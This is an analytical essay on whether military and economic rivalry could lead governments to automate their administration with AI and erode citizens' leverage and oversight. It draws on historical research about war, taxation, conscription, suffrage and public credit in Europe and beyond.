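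Von Knebel relies on historical research for democracy's advantages and on forecasts for their decline, and notes that modern democracy is so recent that there are few cases to learn from. If the forecasts are right, a state could become more competitive by giving up democratic control altogether. Rivalry would then tempt governments to do that as well as to rush their reviews, and careful procurement would not remove the temptation.

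### Why democratic control might survive

Constitutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Many democracies have ended conscription without taking the vote away from those they no longer call up. Pensioners are an even better example, because their votes lead parties to compete to protect their pensions even though the state doesn't need most of them as workers or soldiers. Courts, parties and the habit of holding elections all give politicians reasons to respect voters, whether or not those voters are economically useful.

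This is a serious objection to at least the simplest form of the argument from citizen leverage. But the state still needs the population as a whole, which includes pensioners, and many pensioners have children who work and pay taxes. A country where almost nobody's work matters would be a much harder test. Constitutions also fail. Von Knebel cites research by Boese and colleagues, which found that only about one in five democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a breakdown. A good constitution may delay the effects of lost leverage for generations or only for a few elections, and no existing case shows which.

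A related reply is that voters would keep their legal power over a state that relied on AI income. They could elect a parliament that taxed AI companies and shared out the money, and could vote out a government that kept the money for itself. Citizens of today's democracies would already have this power when the AI money arrived, unlike the people of oil monarchies when those states grew rich.

*Gradual Disempowerment* answers that sharing out the money would give the state leverage over people who once funded it, because they would now live on its payments. This is convincing if ministers can cut the payments of people who oppose them, but less so if the law fixes the payments and a court can enforce them. However, a court needs someone to carry out its orders, and where software has replaced officials and soldiers, enforcement depends on whose commands the software accepts.

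*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* questions whether people can see how the offices AI would replace make decisions. Governments hired experts to deal with railways, medicines and pollution, and judges and legislators then struggled to follow what the experts were doing. Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court admitted during one pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts learned to check whether an agency had followed the right procedure, which is easier than checking whether its decision was right, and the required procedures multiplied. A recent change to a single number in the US air-quality standards took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

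The paper's remedy is a "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can understand why an agency made a decision and who is responsible for it. AI could greatly reduce the work this takes. A legislator's assistant could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the answer changes under different ones. Someone refused a disability benefit could learn what evidence was missing instead of getting a form letter. Corrections could also spread faster. When a court overturns a decision by one of several thousand examiners, the others may carry on as before, but a repair to a shared system affects every case it handles. Because a mistake in that system would also affect every case, testing becomes more important.

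To make the systems open to inspection, agencies would keep a file on each one, recording its data, error rates, test results, changes and the officials responsible for it. An update that effectively changed a legal rule would need a new public process, just as an amendment to the rule would. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had properly audited its AI. Niu, who is far more worried about AI in government, proposes a compatible measure, a log of the documents that a system found but left out, with the reasons. An auditor could use the log to check whether complaints from small companies were repeatedly left out of the minister's briefings.

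This reply is strongest for large numbers of similar cases under clear rules, such as benefit claims, and weakest where officials have to choose between values, because an AI recommendation can make a political choice look like a technical one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also concedes that an advanced model's own reasons remain unreadable, although judges can't read an official's mind either. An agency could design its explanatory chatbot to favour its own proposals, and a company that supplied the software could gain power over the agency. The paper argues that agencies could build the basic arrangement with existing technology, but it reports no results from an agency that has tried it. The design also needs overseers who want to use it, and some legislators would rather blame an agency for unpopular decisions than supervise it.

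## Taxation and bureaucracy under military rivalry

Europe between 1500 and 1800 is the best-studied case of rulers rebuilding their administration under threat from rivals. Medieval kings had lived largely off their own lands and employed few officials. By 1800, several of their successors had tax offices, treasuries and permanent armies that no medieval king could have paid for. According to the war-made-the-state, or bellicist, theory, military rivalry caused this change. If so, rivals can push a government into reorganising its offices, as the pressure claim requires.

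### From war to tax collectors

Charles Tilly, whose work *Gradual Disempowerment* builds on, summarized the theory as "War made the state, and the state made war" and set out the steps in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). A lord at war needs men, weapons, food and transport, or the money to buy them, and must get these from the territory's people. Local nobles want the same money, so the lord must defeat them, buy them off or bring them into the government. The lord also needs officials to assess taxes, keep records and enforce payment, and these officials remain after the war ends. In this account, tax agencies, police forces and many courts began as by-products of paying for armies.

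Bad roads forced medieval kings to leave the defence and taxation of distant provinces to vassals, who took their own share. Tilly calls this indirect rule. Under direct rule, the king's own officials deal with the population, replacing local lords and tax farmers, the private contractors who collected taxes for the crown at a profit. A tax office that replaces its examiners with software also removes people who stood between the central government and the taxpayer.

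The size of a state's bureaucracy depended on how hard its taxes were to collect. Prussia, trying to match the armies of much more populous neighbours, built a structure that Tilly describes as immense. England managed with a relatively small apparatus because it had more trade to tax, and trade is cheaper to tax than land. Holland's small staff is even more surprising because its taxes were high. A large administration could therefore reflect difficulty in collecting taxes as much as the strength of the state.

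Taxes raised for a war rarely came all the way back down. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and Tilly argues that jumps like this set a new floor for peacetime, which economists call a ratchet effect. The justification for taxes could also change. The English had expected their kings to tax them only for war, until Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell drafted a tax bill in 1534 that gave other reasons. This is some support for the recovery claim, though people may still be able to control a tax that stays high.

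### When money decides wars

Medieval kings also fought constantly, but most built very little state capacity. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, attribute the difference to the growing importance of money in war. Cannon spread after 1400 and could destroy within hours a castle that had once held out for a year. Engineers responded with massive, expensive fortresses of earth and brick, and rulers began to train and pay soldiers all year round. Historians call these changes the Military Revolution. Armies and navies regularly took 80% or more of government spending.

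In the model, two rulers each decide how many districts to place under their own tax collectors. In every district, a local power holder keeps the taxes and resists losing them. Each ruler starts where resistance is weakest, so each extra unit of revenue costs more than the last. Raising revenue R costs cR² in total, and c is higher where regional lords are strong or the population is divided. Without war, a ruler collects R in each of two periods and gains 2R − cR², which is greatest when R = 1/c.

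War breaks out with probability θ. Both rulers then spend their first-period revenue on fighting, and in the second period the winner takes the revenue of both countries. If the armies are the same size, a ruler's odds of winning are the ratio of that ruler's revenue to the rival's, raised to the power λ. Each ruler is then equally likely to win when λ is 0, and a ruler with twice the rival's revenue has odds of two to one when λ is 1.

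Suppose the two countries are identical, and consider one extra unit of revenue. In peace it is worth 2, one for each period. In war the ruler spends the first unit on the army and keeps the second only half the time, so it is worth 1/2, a loss of 3/2. But the extra unit also raises the ruler's chance of taking everything, and that is worth λ/2. The threat of war therefore encourages tax collection only when λ is above 3. Each ruler builds revenue of (1/c) × [1 + θ(λ − 3)/4], which gives these results if the chance of war is one half:

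| λ | Chance that a ruler with twice the revenue wins | Revenue each ruler builds, compared with peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% less |
| 1 | 67% | 25% less |
| 3 | 89% | the same |
| 5 | 97% | 25% more |

When money has little effect on who wins a war, a full treasury mainly makes a state a more attractive target. Gennaioli and Voth can guarantee a single solution only for λ up to 1, so they study stronger effects of money with a simpler formula for the chance of winning. This formula produces the same pattern with different thresholds.

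The simpler version also covers countries that differ from each other. A ruler facing war builds more than in peace only if λ is above three quarters of that country's c. With λ at 0.8 and the chance of war still one half, the ruler of a cohesive country with a c of 1 raises about 4% more than in peace, while the ruler of a divided country with a c of 1.2 raises about 6% less. If the divided country is also much less effective in battle, its revenue falls further as money becomes more important. Its ruler stops competing because the rival would probably win and take the proceeds of any reform.

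This complicates the claim that rivalry puts pressure on governments. In the two-state tax-office game, rivalry pushed both governments in the same direction, but here it leads one to press ahead and the other to give up.

### Battles and budgets

Gennaioli and Voth compared the model with 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage didn't help. After 1650 the richer side won more often than its opponent, and its chances improved as the revenue gap widened.

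States also diverged in how much tax they collected. Gennaioli and Voth measure tax pressure as revenue per person divided by the country's daily urban wage, so that rich countries don't look better organised just because they had more to tax. Between 1500 and the 1780s, England's figure rose from 1.5 days' wages to 15.5, while the Ottoman Empire's fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5% of it in 1780.

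Divided states often fell behind. The study classifies states as divided based on their size, their ethnic or linguistic variety and the number of separate states on their territory in 1300. After 1650, tax pressure fell in a third of the half-century periods observed for divided states and in an eighth of those for cohesive ones. The closest test of rivalry's own effect uses wars among a state's neighbours, since the state did not choose those wars. States surrounded by frequent war raised taxes more slowly than average before 1650, whether or not they were cohesive, but after 1650 only the divided ones did.

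The evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it, and Gennaioli and Voth present it as correlations. The estimated effect of money on victory is larger after 1650 than before, but the earlier estimate rests on only 38 battles, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The main tax regressions use 53 observations.

Still, the model is useful for thinking about automated administration, where the corresponding question is how much the quality of government offices affects the outcome of a contest between states. If it matters as little as money did when λ was near zero, a government that rushed to automate because of a rival would be making a mistake.

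### Did weaker states disappear?

Small states survived centuries of military rivalry in Europe, which is evidence against the idea that such rivalry selected for large, well-funded states. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790 and found that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, but a few very large states account for that increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly less than modern Malta.

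Abramson attributes Europe's political fragmentation to trade. Before mass conscription, a rich town could hire an army, and in the fifteenth century Venice had 60% more revenue than France. Towns could afford to stay independent where commerce revived, from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy. Large states formed where there were few such towns. Since politics also affects where towns grow, Abramson used chance variation in how well the climate suited cereals to isolate the effect of towns, and found that they did cause fragmentation.

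Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, combined Abramson's maps with records of 346 wars between states and found support for Tilly's argument. From 1490 to 1790 the number of states fell only from 263 to 215, but the chance that two random points in Europe lay in the same state rose from 9% to 23%. Large states gained land much faster in war than in peace, and states that had already gained land by fighting tended to gain more. Small states disappeared more often than large ones during wars, but less often in peacetime. This may be why Abramson, who did not separate war from peace, found that large states were more fragile.

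The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. If two kingdoms take most of a region and ten free towns survive, the typical state is still small, but most of the land belongs to a kingdom. Cederman and colleagues themselves find little support for a "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest. France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war, while Prussia grew mostly through war. Borders are also only indirect evidence about how states were administered. A king could conquer a province and leave its old tax collectors in place, as the Ottomans usually did.

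In Latin America, researchers can study rivalry among states that almost all survived. In 1860 Paraguay had a stronger state than Argentina, with better schools and security forces. It survived a terrible defeat by Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay in the war of 1864 to 1870, but fell behind over the following decades. Schenoni argues in *Bringing War Back In* that victory legitimizes wartime taxes and the politicians behind them, while defeat discredits both. On the Broadstreet blog, Schenoni reports that for more than twenty years after losing a war, countries had lower revenue per person and fewer miles of railway than they would have had otherwise. The comparison assumes that winners and losers would have developed alike without the war, which is plausible because they had developed similarly before it.

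If Schenoni is right, luck can entrench an administrative system. A government that automated its offices and then won a confrontation might keep the systems because it had won, whether or not they had helped. If a government that audited its systems carefully were defeated, its auditors might lose influence even though the audits had not caused the defeat.

Some scholars give war a smaller role in state formation. Cederman and colleagues summarise work by Grzymala-Busse, who traces the modern state to medieval institutions, especially the Catholic Church, and by Gorski and Sharma, who stress marriage and inheritance. Once the eldest son inherited everything, families stopped dividing their lands in each generation. In East Asia, according to Huang and Kang, states formed in the first millennium AD mainly by emulation and learning. These accounts don't exclude war, but they show that many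 countries can develop similar offices without a rival forcing them to.

Later evidence gives even less support to the idea that rivalry automatically raises taxes. In a working paper, *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation*, Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar (2016) found that rivalry alone had no significant effect on taxes between 1815 and 1945. After 1945, democracies with strong allies at first responded to military pressure by lowering taxes, apparently because their allies carried part of the defence burden. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes. If these findings hold up, an alliance can free a government from having to match its rival's administration.

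### What happened to representation

After Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, it replaced the tax farmers with salaried officials and suppressed the Silesian Estates, the assembly that had represented the region's interests. Annual tax revenue more than doubled. According to Gennaioli and Voth, historians generally credit both changes, and because they came together, nobody can say how much each contributed. A minister who automated an office and shortened its appeals procedure at the same time would also be unable to separate the two effects, and might credit the gains to the shorter procedure.

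Poland kept its assembly of nobles, the sejm, which required unanimity. A single member could block a reform, and attempts to strengthen the state failed there. With a twentieth of England's revenue and a divided elite, Poland couldn't defend itself, and its neighbours gradually annexed all of its territory.

Britain had a powerful parliament after 1688 and raised taxes more successfully than almost any other state, even though these two cases suggest that representation weakens a state under threat. In an extension of the model, Gennaioli and Voth allow a ruler to guarantee local power holders a share of the revenue from centralised districts. The ruler keeps a smaller fraction but meets less resistance, and can end up with more money overall. They cite research by Dincecco, who found that constrained governments in Europe taxed more than fragmented or absolutist ones between 1650 and 1913.

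Poland's problem may have been the kind of check it placed on its rulers. An assembly that decides by majority can refuse a tax, but it can also approve one and hold its members to the decision, so a ruler gains something by bargaining with it. When any single noble can block everything, the ruler has nothing to bargain for. Oversight of automated systems could fail in the same way if every objector could halt a system and no one had the authority to approve an improved version.

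In the model, only people who can obstruct the ruler receive guarantees, and the peasants who paid many of the taxes are not a party to the bargain. Tilly's account also includes ordinary people, who won guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal when they resisted vigorously, especially if part of the ruling class took their side. In both accounts, rulers made concessions because they needed something from people who could obstruct or resist them.

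Military rivalry could also end without such a bargain, as it did in China. *A Dynamic Theory of World Politics* (Hui 2010) compares early modern Europe with the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC, which were also independent rivals. The state of Qin conquered all the others, which no state in Europe managed to do for good. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui) argues that scholars should stop treating Europe's balance of power as normal. A state bent on domination normally meets hostile alliances and rising costs, but it can overcome them by dividing its enemies, using ruthless tactics and reforming itself.

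Qin did all of this. The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled* (2008) describes Qin's reforms as comprehensive and connects them with Legalism, a doctrine of maximising state power through strict regulation and cruel punishment. Early constitutional rights emerged but did not last, as the title of an earlier article by Hui, *The Emergence and Demise of Nascent Constitutional Rights* (2001), indicates. Qin won the competition between states, but within about fifteen years of unification its officials agreed that a deer was a horse.

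Qin seems to contradict Gennaioli and Voth, who list the Warring States among places where constant war did not produce highly capable, centralised states. Its reforms suggest that rivalry can build a strong administration without the expensive fortresses and navies of early modern Europe. Qin also casts doubt on the view that competition favours accountable government in the long run, which may hold only if no state ever wins outright.

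### How fast the new administration spread

European rulers copied each other slowly. Richer states began to win more battles reliably only about 250 years after cannon spread. England's tenfold rise in tax pressure took some 280 years, an average of less than 1% a year. France fought its neighbours for most of that time and was still using tax farmers when the Revolution began in 1789. Tilly thought direct rule remained the exception in Europe until then. Even the effects Schenoni found in Latin America built up over two decades.

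A country's whole administration changed over generations, although individual steps could be much quicker, particularly when a conqueror imposed them, as Prussia did in Silesia. The slow overall pace gave taxpayers, assemblies and courts time to learn what the new offices did and to organise against them. None of these studies measured how long that took, so they can't show whether an oversight gap opened in early modern Europe. They do show that rivalry did not by itself make administrative change fast, even when defeat could cost a ruler the throne.

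Some causes of the delay don't apply to software. A king had to find and train literate officials, build roads and overcome armed nobles, whereas an agency with digital records can install new software in weeks. The political obstacles could last longer, because making a system cheaper doesn't answer the objections of regional governments, unions or courts. In the model, c may therefore still be high even though the technology has become cheap.

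### How far the comparison with AI reaches

AI administration resembles the early modern tax office in some important ways. It may increase what a state can collect and do, it takes work away from people who had some independence, and rivals can see and copy it. Tilly quotes the political scientist George Modelski on Peter the Great, who rebuilt Russia on Dutch models. Officials today study Estonia for similar reasons. Any advantage will also depend on the country, since a government that can't get its agencies to share records may gain little from software that makes its neighbour powerful.

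The threat of conquest that drove this copying is much weaker now. Conquest made European territory more concentrated until the early twentieth century, when the trend reversed. Cederman and colleagues calculate that the chance of two random points in Europe lying in the same state briefly reached about 37% during the Second World War and fell to 17% after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Norms against conquest and the strength of nationalism both help explain the reversal. Few finance ministers today have reason to fear, as Poland's rulers did, that their country will cease to exist if they don't reform.

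Low-cost software could weaken a legislature's bargaining power. Early modern rulers had to bargain because armies and tax offices were expensive, and the people who paid for them could ask for something in return. A legislature gets a similar opportunity whenever a government needs new money for a large project. But if an AI system costs little and pays for itself by replacing staff, a minister may never have to ask the legislature for money. The government would gain capacity, as Prussia and Britain did, without the negotiation that sometimes came with it.

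Tilly described a similar pattern in the armies of many newer states. European rulers had built their forces through long struggles with their own populations, and the resulting agreements left the rulers vulnerable to courts, assemblies and the withdrawal of credit. States that received weapons and training from a foreign patron never had to make those agreements, and their armies often overshadowed every other institution. Administrative software can't stage a coup as an army can, but a government that buys it ready-made from abroad can also avoid bargaining with its own population, and unlike most of Tilly's European rulers, it could do so within a single term of office.

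## Conscription and what citizens received for it

Early modern rulers made most of their bargains with people who had money or could block a tax. Conscription, or compulsory military service, gave poor men something to bargain with, because a threatened state badly needed their service. Several political scientists think many men got the vote this way. If they are right, citizens could lose influence when technology makes their service unnecessary.

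### Rivals copied the army but not the vote

In 1793 France was losing a war against several European powers, and its revolutionary government declared that it could oblige anyone to defend the country. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against the French, wrote that their new force "beggared all imagination" (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011, *Testing Clausewitz*). Prussia began reforms after Napoleon crushed its army at Jena in 1806. A law of 1814 required Prussian men to spend five years in the army, two of them in reserve, and fourteen in the militia.

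French kings had drafted men from time to time since 1636, but those with money could usually avoid serving. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, call conscription universal only if nobody can escape it by owning property or paying a substitute. France met that standard in 1793 and 1794, but Napoleon let the wealthy buy their way out again. By the same standard, conscription became universal in Prussia in 1813, Austria in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874, although well-off Prussians still found ways to avoid it.

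Most of these governments had recently lost a war or had reason to fear one. Austria had lost to Prussia in 1866, Russia had lost the Crimean War in 1856, and American warships had forced Japan to open its ports. These dates are consistent with competition between states driving the spread of conscription, but governments may also have copied successful armies they didn't fear. Conscription spread slowly, with eighty years between the French decree and the Russian reform.

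Political rights did not spread with conscription. Even in France, the constitution of 1793 promised universal suffrage but never took effect. Prussia abolished serfdom and set up elected town councils, and Russia freed its serfs, but neither became a democracy. When Russia and Japan made conscription universal, neither had an elected national parliament. The German Empire gave all men a vote in 1871, but Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) point out in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that real power lay with an upper chamber controlled by Prussia, whose own voting system was weighted towards the rich.

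Rivals copied schools more readily. Prussia led in the nineteenth century, with reforms meant to produce both useful citizens and good soldiers. After losing to Prussia in 1871, France greatly expanded mass schooling with the explicit aim of reversing that defeat. Onorato and colleagues cite Aghion, Persson and Rouzet for the idea that states invest in both education and armies when they face a threat. Alesina, Reich and Riboni make a broader argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that once states relied on conscripts, elites provided more public goods and took less for themselves so that people would accept war. In their account, elites also tried to give the population a single national identity. A conscript's children might therefore attend a school that taught them to obey, and their parents might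 have no say in the curriculum.

### Railways made mass armies possible

One reason for the long delay was that no state could feed an army of millions. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but their food had to come from the surrounding land or by wagon. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railways removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command men spread over a much larger area.

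Onorato and colleagues tested this explanation on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war. They found no jump in army size after 1789, the year of the French Revolution. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. Effective cruise missiles, which let states destroy distant targets with fewer soldiers nearby, appeared around 1970. After that year, the share of the population under arms fell back to roughly its level before 1859.

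The two world wars account for most of the rise, and many other things changed after 1859. But countries with more railway track also mobilised more of their people, which is more direct support for the explanation. Governments planning for war might have built the railways for that purpose, but Onorato and colleagues cite Bogart's finding that threatened governments tended to take over existing railways and seldom built more track. The evidence that technology ended the mass army is weaker than the evidence that it began it, because they have no similar answer for missiles and great powers fought few wars after 1970.

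Cederman and colleagues give nationalism a larger role. They examined 118 wars involving major powers since 1495 and found that the bloodiest wars became much deadlier sometime between 1770 and 1810, well before railways. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Onorato and colleagues' study, because a state can lose more men over a long war without having more of them in the field at once. Railways could carry and feed millions of men, but those men still had to be willing to fight, and Onorato and colleagues also found that literacy, their rough measure of nationalism, was associated with larger armies where railways were extensive.

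### Why a ruler might give soldiers the vote

In *Forged Through Fire*, which begins with ancient Athens and Rome, John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth explain the spread of democracy partly by this need for willing soldiers. According to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, the book argues that medieval rulers could ignore the peasants because they relied on heavy cavalry, while rulers who needed a large infantry had to concede some rights. The mass wars that began in the eighteenth century then led to modern democracy. Ferejohn worries that professional armies and robots "make ordinary people less important to defending the homeland".

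Ticchi and Vindigni turned a similar idea into a formal model. An officer can force a conscript to march but can't easily tell whether he is fighting as hard as he could. The ruling class therefore has to give soldiers a reason to want victory. It can promise them money, but once the danger has passed it will be tempted to stop paying. It can instead give them the vote, which is harder to take back and lets them tax the rich themselves.

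As an example with invented numbers, suppose that voters would take a fifth of the ruling class's income, and that soldiers will fight only for payments almost as large. If the ruling class breaks its promise, the soldiers won't fight in the next war, and the enemy will permanently take a share φ of the ruling class's income. The chance of another war is 50% in the year after a war ends and 5% in each later year. The ruling class values each year at 90% of the one before.

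In the model, breaking a promise just after a war loses the ruling class an expected 0.53φ of the value of its future income, but only 0.28φ once peace has settled. The ruling class keeps its promise if this loss is greater than the roughly one fifth of that value it would save by breaking it. It has to grant the vote only once, right after the war, so it keeps that promise if φ is at least 38%. Payments have to continue through settled peace, so it keeps paying only if φ is at least about 70%.

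| Share of income the ruling class would lose in defeat | What soldiers receive |
|---|---|
| Below 38% | Nothing |
| 38% to about 70% | The vote |
| Above about 70% | Payments without the vote |

Moderate danger is therefore better for democracy than extreme danger. A ruling class that stands to lose nearly everything can be trusted to keep paying, so it does not have to give up power. Ticchi and Vindigni think this describes Germany, which had few natural borders and introduced sickness insurance, accident insurance and pensions in the 1880s without becoming a democracy. The sea protected Britain, which introduced conscription in 1916 and passed a law near the end of the war that raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million.

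The model explains something a simpler theory would miss, but nobody has measured φ for Germany or Britain, so a researcher could easily decide that a country faced moderate danger after learning that it became a democracy. The model also treats the vote as permanent. After the American Civil War, Republicans argued that Black men had earned the vote by fighting for the Union, and a constitutional amendment gave it to them. Whites-only primaries and other devices later denied many of them an effective vote, and the Supreme Court did not strike down those primaries until 1944, when the country again needed Black soldiers.

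### Whether conscripts really got the vote in return

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, ran the most direct test of the bargain. They studied countries where some men still couldn't vote, from 1817 to 2000, and found 47 extensions of male suffrage in 1,371 country-years. Conscription alone made no clear difference. But when a country with conscription was at war, the estimated chance of an extension in a given year was 11.9%, compared with 2.3% with conscription in peacetime and about 1.5% without conscription, whether or not there was a war.

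Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and wider moves to democracy, even just after wars. This suggests that rulers did not extend the vote out of fear that men who now had weapons and training would revolt. If they had, the danger should have been greatest when the soldiers came home, and rulers should have made other concessions too, such as giving up control over who formed the government. Conscription also did not make countries more likely to extend the vote to women alone, which makes sense if the vote was a reward for service, because states rarely conscripted women.

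Canada is an unusually clear example. In 1917, when it needed conscripts and the draft was unpopular, it gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21. The statistical result is less secure because it rests on only 47 extensions of the vote, so a few wartime cases could change it a lot. Governments can also extend the vote both because they fear revolt and because they need soldiers. The Kaiser promised Prussians an equal vote in 1917 to keep them fighting, but Germany became a democracy only after defeat, when revolution was a real threat.

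Countries have also extended the vote without fighting a major war. Britain did so in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it also had no conscription. Ticchi and Vindigni accept that fear of revolution and disputes within the elite explain those reforms better. Denmark introduced universal suffrage in 1915, Sweden in 1918 and the Netherlands in 1919, though all three stayed out of the First World War. Their governments may have expected to need soldiers, but they may equally have followed their neighbours or feared unrest at home. Ticchi and Vindigni also suggest that democracy was fragile in Latin America because the region had no mass wars, but much of the region became democratic in the 1980s without a mass war.

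The vote did not guarantee citizens control over the government, and in imperial Germany it did not give them that control. An army of ordinary citizens did not protect democracy either. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription made coups no less likely. Conscripts helped to overthrow Chile's elected government in 1973, and Argentina had several coups while it had conscription. French conscripts refused to join a rising against President de Gaulle, but this seems to have been an exception. In a disciplined army, a soldier who wants to refuse can't easily find out whether others will refuse too.

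Officials may be just as unlikely to refuse an unlawful order. Keeping people in an agency protects the public much better if they can talk to each other and report abuses safely.

### Taxing the rich to pay for war

Governments could also compensate soldiers through the tax system. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argued that mass warfare led people to demand that the rich pay more tax. In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later book, Hemel reports that the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the First World War, and from 10% to 17% in countries that didn't. Neither universal male suffrage nor high inequality had the same effect.

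Scheve and Stasavage think that ideas of fairness explain the change. If the state conscripted poor men to fight, it seemed fair to tax rich men more. They sorted British parliamentary speeches by their arguments about fair taxation. The share of speeches arguing that higher taxes would make up for some other unfairness in what the state did rose from less than 6% before the war to 62% during it.

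Hemel replies that the masses may simply have had more bargaining power, because only they could supply enough young men. Politicians could then have used fairness to justify concessions they had to make anyway. Neither explanation easily accounts for why the top American income tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War ended, then fell just as more troops went to Vietnam.

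Other studies have found limits to the effect of mass war on taxes. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, conclude that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the resources to prevent it. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found across 20 developed economies that the increases were much smaller where war had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments there wanted investors to rebuild. Scheve told Stanford News, in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, that democracies responded to mass mobilisation with much higher taxes on the rich than non-democracies did. Soldiers seem to have gained more where they, or people who sympathised with them, already had some political power.

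### When rulers could buy weapons instead

Western European states developed modern weapons as their economies modernised. Their rulers became better at suppressing revolts, but their people became richer and better able to demand rights. Rulers elsewhere could import the weapons long before their countries had similar economies. Hariri and Wingender call this a "coercive imbalance" in *The Perils of Modern Arms*. A small loyal force with modern arms could hold off a large crowd, and a ruler with such a force needed fewer conscripts and less tax.

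*Jumping the Gun* (2023) traced the spread of 29 military technologies through every independent country from 1820 to 2010. It found that, among autocracies with similar incomes, those with better weapons than the typical autocracy were only half as likely to become democracies. Popular resistance made a move to democracy more likely only where weapons had not outpaced economic development.

An autocrat who expects trouble may buy more weapons, so the causation could partly be reversed. Hariri and Wingender say they have evidence that the weapons were a cause. They also found that countries with a coercive imbalance had more corrupt and less capable bureaucracies, perhaps because their rulers could stay in power without a good tax office.

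### What citizens could withhold

Citizens gained most when the state needed them to serve willingly and could not easily replace them. Napoleon could draft men, but *Drafting the Great Army* describes draft dodging as an early obstacle to his plans. Earlier rulers had often avoided this problem by hiring foreigners. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army in its long war with Spain, and over four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years' War. A ruler who can hire soldiers abroad has less reason to offer rights to people at home.

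This history supports the concern that people will lose leverage if AI can do what states need from them. Autonomous weapons could be an even better substitute for citizen soldiers than foreign troops, who expected wages and could change sides. But nearly all of the evidence is about how people gain rights rather than how they lose them. Democracy also spread to many more countries after the 1970s, when great powers already needed fewer soldiers, so citizens must have had other sources of influence, including their work and taxes. AI might also replace those.

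Clerks are in a weaker position than conscripts were. A minister can't fully observe how hard they work either, and a strike in the pensions office could soon become a crisis. But industrial states at war put up to a tenth of their people, or more, into uniform. A single office employs far fewer people and can often train replacements. None of these cases shows clerks winning rights for the wider public by withholding their work.

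People who claim benefits have even less to withhold, because the government would save money if they stopped applying. They depend on votes, courts and public sympathy, so the oversight gap threatens them more than any loss of leverage does. The history of conscription is a much better guide to what could happen if governments automated their armies and police, or if AI replaced most of the workers they tax.

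## When rivalry strengthened parliaments, audit and rights

Governments at war need loans as well as soldiers, and lenders can usually refuse. England's Stuart kings tried to get round this by forcing people to lend. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for their money. By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow in London or abroad.

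### Why a king with less power could borrow more

A king who defaults may find it hard to borrow again, which gives him some reason to repay. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain why this reason fails in wartime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a king owes £100 and that being able to borrow in future is worth £20 a year to him. If he values each year at 90% of the one before, his future credit is worth £180, so he repays. If he may soon lose a war and his throne, he might value each year at only half the one before. His future credit is then worth £20, so he keeps the £100. Lenders can work this out too, so they refuse him or charge high interest just when he most needs the money.

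In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, then closed off the Crown's usual ways of defaulting on loans. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent. The Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also gained a right that no earlier parliament had held, to audit government spending. It set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the government borrowed through the new Bank of England. The Bank would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying interest, so a king who defaulted on old loans would have lost access to his current one.

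William accepted these limits because he wanted to fight France, and Parliament gave him the taxes to do it. Government debt rose from about £1 million (2 to 3% of national income) in 1688 to nearly £17 million (about 40%) in 1697. The government paid 14% interest on long-term loans in 1693, between 6 and 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast think England could not have beaten France without this borrowing.

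If they are right, a check on the ruler made the state stronger against its rival. But the people who benefited most directly were rich, and few of William's subjects could vote.

### Did credit really improve because of Parliament?

The dates are a problem for this account, because the government was still paying 14% interest five years after the Revolution. Sussman and Yafeh found in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the risk premium on British debt, the extra interest lenders demand to cover the risk of default, stayed high and even rose in the following decades. For much of the eighteenth century, British interest rates also moved with wars and political instability.

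Other critics say that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that courts did not suddenly protect property better afterwards. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, summarises these objections and defends the Revolution's importance, but points to different reforms from those North and Weingast chose. Charles II also owed more than a million pounds by the time he suspended repayments in 1672, so lenders had not always shunned the Stuarts.

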